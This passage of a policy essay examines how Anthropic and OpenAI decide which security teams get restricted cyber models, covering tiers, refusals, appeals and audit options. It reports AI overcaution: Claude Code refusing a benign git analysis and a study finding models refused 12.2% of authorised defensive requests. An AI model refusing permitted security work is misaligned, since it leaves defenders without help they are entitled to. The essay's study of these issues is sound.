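According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an administrator applies through an online portal on behalf of the whole organisation and can't edit or cancel the application after submitting it.

Anthropic first checks who the applicant is. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they want to do.

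The organisation must then attest that it protects its own accounts. For Defense Access, it has to use multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password, and at least every seven days it must replace the keys its software uses to reach the model. Anthropic will tighten both rules on 15 December. The higher tiers also require background checks, devices the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. These precautions matter because an attacker could reach the model by breaking into an approved member's account.

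Red Team applicants need outside evidence as well. A company with its own red team can show, for example, a current security certificate or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the system being tested approves each test in advance, and provide evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications.

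A specialist testing firm can qualify with any one of these in its own name: a recent credit in the CVE list of publicly known software flaws, authority to add entries to that list, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of security teams), or a recognised testing accreditation. To qualify without any of these, a smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers, and show a recent report, contract or client reference.

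Suppose three experienced testers left a large company in September 2026 to start their own firm. In December, the firm is too young to use the second set of evidence, and flaws the testers found for their old employer don't count because they aren't credited to the new firm. The testers could look for a new flaw and have the firm credited for it, seek an accreditation, or wait until September 2027. Anthropic warns that even the right evidence does not guarantee approval.

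They could probably get Defense Access in the meantime, but it would not cover the penetration tests they sell. They would also need separate approval to use the model for any client work. Anthropic currently allows client work if the firm's own staff run the model and the client sees only the finished work. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model.

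An established bank would meet these requirements much more easily, because it probably already has the certificates and the bug bounty program. But the rules are specific enough for a new firm to see what it lacks, which was not true of Glasswing in April.

### Grounds that depend on Anthropic's judgement

Some applicants can meet every technical requirement and still be refused. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed five broad reasons why an organisation might not have access:

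- its main business is not defence
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does
- the law where it operates could force it to hand over access, or someone could divert the model's capabilities
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers
- it has applied for a tier with stricter requirements than it can meet

The third and fourth reasons depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic did not list the countries it was worried about or say how much military work was too much. A security company in a country with broad surveillance laws could improve its own systems but not change the laws.

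The early December version of the page omits the list of grounds for refusal and gives much more detail about evidence. This helps most applicants, but a company that Anthropic is likely to refuse because of its location or customers can no longer learn that from the page before applying. Anthropic has not announced that it dropped these grounds, so it may still use them.

### Decisions, monitoring and withdrawal

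Anthropic emails each applicant a decision or a request for more information. If an applicant for a higher tier qualifies for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while the review continues.

Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. The short wait should make it easy to fix an honest mistake, such as a missing document. But Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to give reasons for a refusal, so an applicant that doesn't know what was wrong may send the same evidence again. Anthropic also doesn't state there whether a different person reviews the second application.

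Anthropic's program page does not describe an appeal process. The company's general *Safeguards* help pages include an article on warnings and appeals, but the program page does not direct rejected applicants to it.

After approval, Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and people review some of the activity that its automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data retention. In every tier, Anthropic forbids activities such as extortion, the mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that others can't use it.

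Anthropic says it may "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In October, the page said Anthropic might do so but did not mention violations. The newer wording protects members slightly more because it ties withdrawal to misconduct, but Anthropic still decides what counts as a violation. It specifies no minimum notice period and describes no procedure for members to respond. It does state in advance that it may remove a member for using the program to serve customers without approval.

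Anthropic warns approved members that the model may still refuse permitted work. In a September acceptance email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow the uses described in the application, and it provided a form for contesting mistaken blocks. The program page does not offer organisations a similar way to contest a rejected application.

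### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began with a broader approach, a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber that it started in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described the pilot as a framework based on identity and trust. Applicants went through an automated identity check.

In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests from vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and that it said it wanted its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". Anthropic had announced its roughly 50 Glasswing members a week earlier.

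Individuals could verify their identities, while companies requested access for a team. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explained that users who wanted a higher tier had to provide further proof that they were genuine defenders. OpenAI named some of the participants, including US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. It also gave the model to government AI institutes in the United States and Britain so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

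By August, OpenAI was running its cyber work under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that customers in the higher tier would get a more advanced model. OpenAI restricted this model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to approved users.

OpenAI became more selective as its models improved. When it introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, it let ordinary users do defensive tasks such as reviewing code but blocked them from creating exploits. It promised Daybreak users that they could eventually do more, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model's full cyber abilities. The group included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, but OpenAI declined to name the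 organisations (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI followed the same pattern on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. It first gave the model to selected Daybreak Red customers and said it would extend access to the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). A Red customer could therefore have passed OpenAI's checks and still had to wait while a competitor used the model.

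OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cyber risk under its safety framework, up from "High" for the previous cyber model. A gradual release is easy to justify for such a model, because OpenAI can watch how a few customers use it before admitting more. But OpenAI needs more than identity checks to choose which customers go first.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches to choosing defenders have become more similar. Anthropic started with a small private list and then opened applications, while OpenAI started with identity checks and later added smaller groups with the highest level of access.

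### Complaints from those left out

Some people have complained that the safeguards interrupted their ordinary work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options of the source-code tool git. The model refused. Helton contrasted this with the organisations that Anthropic had "hand-selected" for Mythos.

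Anthropic has admitted that such cases happen. When it launched Fable 5, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might affect some legitimate security work. Anthropic offers affected professionals a verification program, which should help many of them, but Helton would have had to prove a professional identity to do something that was arguably not risky.

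Independent researchers can still get only Defense Access. They can check whether a reported flaw is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. An individual who does the same work as a professional red team would have to set up or join a qualifying organisation.

Open-source maintainers have more options, because they may not need the model themselves if someone else can use it to examine their code. In October Anthropic began offering free, regular scans to projects that ask for them. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) explains that some organisations had asked for all the model's findings on their software, including unreviewed ones. The new service delivers reports faster, but they may contain errors that the maintainers have to catch. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of usage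 credits for groups that help secure open-source projects.

Companies can get similar indirect help. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. If so, many organisations don't need to pass strict vetting to benefit from a restricted model. A red team still needs to pass it, because most of its work involves tasks the product doesn't support.

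Both developers have also offered help to public services that could not easily pay for it. Anthropic says it has offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

Foreign governments have a harder problem, because money and technical help don't remove their dependence on American decisions. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. But a European power company's application for the Specialized tier would still go through a review involving the US government, and Anthropic has not published the criteria that officials use. A foreign company could reasonably worry that reviewers would consider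 American interests as well as the company's trustworthiness. The US government has legitimate reasons to be involved, since it may know about hostile spies or front companies that Anthropic can't detect.

### What early access has produced

Glasswing members had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. In October Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws of all severities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 between April and October. By then, more than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated high or critical, which is the figure comparable to the 10,000 from May.

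Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, because its figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. That would mean well over 600,000 flaws, but this is an extrapolation, and the partners that answered may not be typical, since those that found many flaws might have been more likely to reply.

Finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The 129,000 figure is the number of flaws found, so it can't be used to tell how many of those flaws members have repaired.

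CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. At the time, the product ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was available to the public, so those repairs are not evidence that giving selected organisations early access to Mythos is valuable.

In OpenAI's best example, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. OpenAI ran the model itself and passed on the results, so Firefox's users benefited without OpenAI having to decide whether to give Mozilla access.

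The results show that these models help defenders, but are weaker evidence that the developers chose the right defenders. Large software companies would probably have found many flaws with such a model no matter how Anthropic had selected them. A better test would compare the selected companies with organisations that Anthropic refused, or measure how many attacks the early repairs prevented.

The Cyber Verification Program page gives no figures for applications, refusals, mistaken blocks or members removed for misuse. Anthropic could roughly estimate mistaken refusals fairly easily, since applicants can reapply after a week. If many succeeded the second time with essentially the same evidence, the first reviews were probably unreliable.

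## What would AI developers gain and lose by copying the root programs?

An AI developer that copied the root programs would decide alone which defenders to trust, explain its decisions only when it chose to, and offer no outside appeal. It could reject applicants it distrusted even if it had no proof against them. But it would have little chance of finding out when it had rejected the wrong people. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends largely on how much damage one malicious user could do.

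### The case for deciding privately

Attackers can disguise themselves as defenders. A criminal group could register a company, hire two certified testers, publish a web page about its services and wait a year. It would then need little more than a client reference to meet Anthropic's conditions for a small testing firm. If Anthropic had to accept every firm that met those conditions, it would have to accept the criminals too. This risk is probably the best reason for AI developers to keep the right to refuse applicants who meet every condition, as the root programs do with CAs that pass every technical test.

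Even honest members are a risk. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to giving defenders better access than attackers, warns that approved organisations will become valuable targets for anyone who wants the model. It suggests giving startups and independent researchers only partial access, partly because large numbers of applicants are hard to vet. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends refusing access by default and carefully choosing a few defenders to receive it.

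Attackers could also prepare for any test they knew about. OpenAI seems to keep at least some of its tests private. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum about its Trusted Access for Cyber program, an applicant with a Korean identity card reported failing an automated check that ran before the identity check could start. Support staff said they couldn't override the result or share the criteria. The applicant's post doesn't include a reason, but an obvious possibility is that OpenAI wants to stop people from gaming the check.

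Some of a developer's evidence may come from a government or another company that wants to stay anonymous. Even critics of secrecy allow for this. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls for written reasons for decisions about AI models but accepts narrow redactions for national security.

A developer may have only hours to act. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) presents developers' ability to respond before a dangerous capability spreads as an advantage of leaving authority with them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also cut off access faster than a root program can, because it can switch off an account directly. When Mozilla and Google blocked eMudhra's weak keys, the block still had to reach users' devices.

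Finally, the developer will get the blame if a member uses its model in an attack. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists managing liability among the reasonable arguments for giving different users different access. It seems fair for the company that carries the liability to make the final decision on whom to admit, since an outside reviewer who forced it to let in an attacker might face no consequences.

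These are good arguments for caution, but they don't all justify refusing to explain or discuss a decision. As with CAs, a developer that has to act within hours can suspend a member first and hear its side afterwards. It can withhold secret evidence and still give reasons to most refused applicants, who probably have a more ordinary problem, such as an expired document.

The argument that applicants could game published criteria applies to some tests more than others. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long specified the strength of encryption or the speed of hardware they cover, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. An AI developer could similarly publish what evidence it wants from applicants but keep its methods for detecting forgeries secret.

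### The case against

OpenAI had trouble with its own closed process in August 2026, when it told people who failed verification for Daybreak that they could not retry or appeal. Support staff could not change or explain a result.

On the same help page, OpenAI apologised for what it called "our error". It had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. It invited users who had received an email about this to verify again under current rules, but gave no guarantee.

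In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing access because of a technical fault after having been approved for more than a month. The user applied again and failed, and support called the new result "definitive". SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report that five researchers had lost access.

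OpenAI's apology doesn't make clear whether the fault let in people who should have failed or shut out people who should have stayed. If it let people in wrongly, this user may never have been eligible. A sentence of explanation could have settled this, but the user received only the result.

Refused applicants can sometimes get help informally. The applicant with the Korean card asked OpenAI staff on the forum to look at the case, as staff had apparently done for someone else. Certigna avoided removal from Windows through similar contact with Microsoft. Informal help works best for people who know whom to ask, so it is a poor way to choose defenders.

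Private decisions also make it hard to rule out favouritism. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) accepts that keeping a model closed can reduce misuse, but warns that its benefit to defenders may then be narrow and depend on how one company chooses to share it. De Mooy is harsher about the list of roughly 100 organisations that the US government had approved by August, calling it an industrial policy without accountability. De Mooy argues that researchers and small firms will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

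*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) complains that no African organisation belonged to Anthropic's Mythos program, and that no African government could do anything about it. Outsiders can't fully check the first claim, because Anthropic did not name most of the program's members. This secrecy also hurt Anthropic, because naming an African member, if there was one, would have been a good answer to the complaint. Anthropic has since opened applications, so the complaint may be out of date.

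New security firms also can't learn from the rejection of other applicants, because they never hear about it, whereas other CAs could learn from Google's explanation of the eMudhra case.

Anthropic has already relaxed one kind of secrecy by letting Glasswing members share their findings and best practices with other companies' security teams and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. Sharing lessons from admission decisions would be a separate step, since that change covered what members learned from using the model.

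### A thousand applicants

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people or organisations apply to use a cyber model, and 20 of them are malicious. The developer screens them and refuses 90% of the malicious applicants (18) and 5% of the honest ones (49). This screening is fairly accurate, but 73% of the refusals are wrong because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones 49 to 1.

The developer can't see that figure. It may eventually find the two attackers it admitted, because they will do damage, but the 49 honest applicants it rejected will probably use another tool. The developer will therefore hear much more about its lenient mistakes than its harsh ones, and is likely to become stricter.

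Suppose a second reviewer looks at all 67 refusals and reverses 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. This admits about 39 more honest applicants, but it also nearly doubles the number of attackers with access, from 2 to 3.8 on average.

If admitting one honest applicant has a benefit of 1 and admitting one malicious applicant does harm H, the net gain from review is 39.2 − 1.8H, before counting the cost of the review itself.

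| Harm per malicious user (H) | Benefit from restored honest users | Harm from admitted malicious users | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.2 | 9 | +30.2 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 36 | +3.2 |
| 50 | 39.2 | 90 | −50.8 |
| 200 | 39.2 | 360 | −320.8 |

Review stops being worthwhile when H reaches about 22. Screening loses the benefit of 49 honest users but prevents the harm from 18 malicious ones, so it is worthwhile once H is above about 2.7. After screening, 931 honest users and two attackers have access, so the program does more harm than good if H is above about 465. If H is between 22 and 465, the developer should therefore run the program and screen applicants, but not offer this review.

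The developer could still offer a better review. If the reviewer reversed only 2% of correct refusals instead of 10%, review would be worthwhile until H reached about 109. The developer could also start restored applicants in a lower tier. If that tier kept half the benefit and removed 80% of the possible harm, review would be worthwhile until H reached about 54, even if the reviewer still reversed 10% of correct refusals.

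The proportion of malicious applicants matters just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 were malicious, the original review would restore 36 honest applicants and admit nine malicious ones, so it would no longer be worthwhile once H reached 4. A developer that attracts many attackers therefore has a much stronger case for refusing to reconsider.

H should include only the extra harm that access makes possible. If an attacker could do the same damage with a model anyone can download, admitting that attacker adds little harm. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* cites a forecast by the models' builders that equivalent models would spread within six to twelve months. If so, a refusal made in April may no longer be justified by the following spring, and the developer should reconsider it. But one successful attack on a power grid could outweigh the work of thousands of honest users,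 so review is easier to justify for the lower tiers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate for its vetting on its program pages. The nearest measurement is of how often models refuse defenders' requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised defensive competition and found that models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The rate was 30.5% when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for equivalent requests without them.

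These figures don't apply to vetting, where the developer looks at documents as well as words. But a developer could use the same method by asking security teams it already knows to be honest to submit test applications, without telling its reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

### What outsiders can check

A certificate authority leaves a public trail of certificates, audit statements and incident reports, from which outsiders could work out Google's likely reasons for removing Netlock.

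A security team leaves almost no comparable public record of its work. It may use a model to read private code or break into a client's network, then write a confidential report. A credit for finding a published flaw shows that the team did some useful work, but not what else it did with the model.

The developer usually holds whatever record exists. But Anthropic is planning a system that would let eligible organisations store their data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic also lets organisations exempt from data retention use the models for internal work, so it may have little to check later in those cases.

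Outsiders have little evidence of how members use the model, so they are unlikely to catch misuse the way a researcher caught eMudhra's weak keys. The developer therefore has to rely more on its initial judgement of each member and on private warnings, which makes strict admission more reasonable.

It also makes private decisions more dangerous, because nobody outside can tell when that judgement is wrong. An AI developer that copied the root programs' discretion without a similar public record would be more closed than the programs themselves.

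### Publishing criteria and giving reasons

A developer could find a middle ground between complete discretion and complete openness by adopting some safeguards and leaving out others, because each has its own drawbacks.

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest root program practice to adopt, and Anthropic already does much of it. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programs that give academics access to AI, found that the programs were generally clear about who could apply but often unclear about what happened next, such as who could authorise other group members or how long access would last. Academic programs probably attract fewer attackers, so their openness about who can apply is only limited evidence that publishing criteria is safe for cyber models.

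The main drawback of publishing the criteria is that attackers can read them too. This matters little when the evidence is hard to fake, because an attacker who knows that Anthropic values credits for published flaws still has to find a flaw. But disclosing a hidden warning sign, such as a payment method linked to past misuse, would let attackers avoid detection just by changing their payment method.

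Published criteria can also be unfair. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and lead to lawsuits. A water utility or school may be an attractive target but have nobody who can pass the tests. The guide proposes favouring software suppliers and security companies whose work protects many others, but this helps the utility only if it is one of their customers.

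RUSI's commentary proposes shared criteria so that a defender would not face different rules from every developer. It notes that standards bodies work slowly and suggests agreeing on minimum disclosures first. However, under shared criteria, a defender refused by one developer could be refused by all of them, which would recreate the root programs' veto.

Giving applicants reasons for a refusal is harder. De Mooy proposes that when the government restricts a model, it should give the developer a written explanation of its evidence, its reasoning and the standard it applied. An AI developer could do the same for defenders it refuses. Telling one applicant that its security certificate has expired, or another that its main business does not seem to be defence, would not help an attacker much.

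It would be riskier to tell an applicant that it looks like a front for a foreign intelligence service. The developer could withhold the reason in such cases, but if it explained every other refusal, an applicant that got no reason could infer that it was under suspicion. This may be acceptable, because a real spy would learn little more than that the disguise had failed, and an honest applicant would know to ask for a review.

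Delaying the explanation for a refusal can help when secrecy is needed only temporarily, for example while the police investigate. But a refused security firm, like a distrusted certificate authority, could lose its clients before it learned the reason.

### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

An AI developer can suspend a member more safely than a root program can remove a CA, because the developer can undo the decision in minutes. Apple may need months to put a root back on every device. If the review is quick, a member suspended by mistake may lose a few days of work.

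Those days could still matter, because a hospital's security team might lose access to the model in the middle of an attack. The developer could reduce this risk by moving the team to a lower tier during the review, unless it suspected the team of misuse that the lower tier would also make possible.

A developer that suspends one account avoids most of the harm caused by a much broader suspension, such as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. More than 40 people, led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, signed a letter protesting against the US government's action, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders, although other leading models had the same weakness.

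### A second reviewer and a deadline

In the invented example, a second reviewer would have 67 cases to consider. At four hours each, that would take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A large AI company can manage that, but only a small number of people can judge both the technical evidence and the security risk. They may already be struggling with new applications, since Anthropic's Red Team reviews are running late.

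A reviewer from the same company can catch a missing document or a misread application, but is less likely to catch favouritism towards the company's partners, especially if the same manager is responsible for both decisions. The developer could hide the applicant's name from the reviewer, but this would work badly for well-known companies and would make identity checks impossible.

Deadlines prevent the silence that TURKTRUST says it met at Apple, but the developer must also decide what happens when it misses one. For the government's review of new models, De Mooy wants a model to go ahead by default once a maximum period ends, unless officials use a legal power to stop it. Approving applicants to a cyber program by default would be reckless, because attackers could flood the queue and wait. Automatic refusal would be safer but would let the developer reject people by ignoring them. The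 developer could instead send overdue cases to a named senior employee, who would have to give the applicant a new date.

### Counting refusals and reversals

Each year a developer could publish how many applications it received, how many it refused and how many refusals it reversed. De Mooy asks the US government for similar yearly figures on the models it reviews. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI developers publish a register of their decisions, from which outsiders could learn how a company governs itself without competitors learning much about its models.

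Publishing these figures has little downside, though figures for a small country or a rare type of applicant could identify someone. Interpreting them is harder. If a developer reversed only 1% of its refusals, its first decisions might be excellent, or its reviewers might be upholding whatever their colleagues had decided.

The developer could estimate how often its vetting decisions are wrong by having people who don't know the original results review a random sample of old cases. The sample should include some approvals, so that reviewers can't assume every case was a refusal. The results would give outsiders a rough error rate, which would be more useful than the number of complaints.

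### Would the new auditors check access decisions?

Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

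None of this covers who gets access to restricted models or how a company treats the applicants it refuses. A company could reasonably count vetting as a control, because keeping attackers away from a cyber model reduces risk during deployment. An auditor could then test whether the vetting works.

But the auditor would probably look for attackers who got in, since the accord is about safety. In the invented example, the auditor would count the two malicious applicants who passed the screening as a safety failure, but not the 49 honest applicants the developer refused. Such an audit could even make the developer stricter, because refusing more people would improve its results.

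The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino describes reports to the board committee but mentions none to the public.

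Anthropic and OpenAI could fill the gap themselves by asking their auditors to examine a sample of approvals, refusals and suspensions. The auditors could see evidence the developers can't publish, and check whether each developer had followed its own criteria and treated partners and competitors alike. Such audits would be the best of these safeguards for detecting favouritism.

It would also give another company sensitive information about defenders, and the developer would be paying its own auditor. CAs pay their auditors too, but researchers can catch what those auditors miss by examining public certificates, and they would have no similar way to check an audit of access decisions.

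Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) argues that decisions about releasing such powerful models are too important to leave to one company. It calls for internationally coordinated independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil society. These measures are mainly meant to help people understand the models, so an audit of access decisions would have to be added.

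### Moving the decision outside the company

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a more radical option, in which regulating bodies run the access tiers instead of developers. Access would then no longer depend on a developer's commercial interest in favouring its partners, but regulators could favour some applicants for political reasons.

A June executive order gave the US government a say in which trusted partners receive new models first. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the government's involvement, according to Tom's Hardware. RUSI's commentary warns that without a shared standard, developers must each negotiate with the government alone, which makes them easier to pressure.

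Developers could themselves need a way to appeal government decisions. In August, senators asked the administration what appeal or remedy a developer would have if officials classed its model as a national security risk, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Defenders could have a more limited right to appeal a developer's refusal, like the narrow review that might suit root programs. An outside reviewer could send a mistaken refusal back to the developer but could not order it to admit anyone. The developer could refuse the same applicant again, but the reviewer could count and publish such cases.
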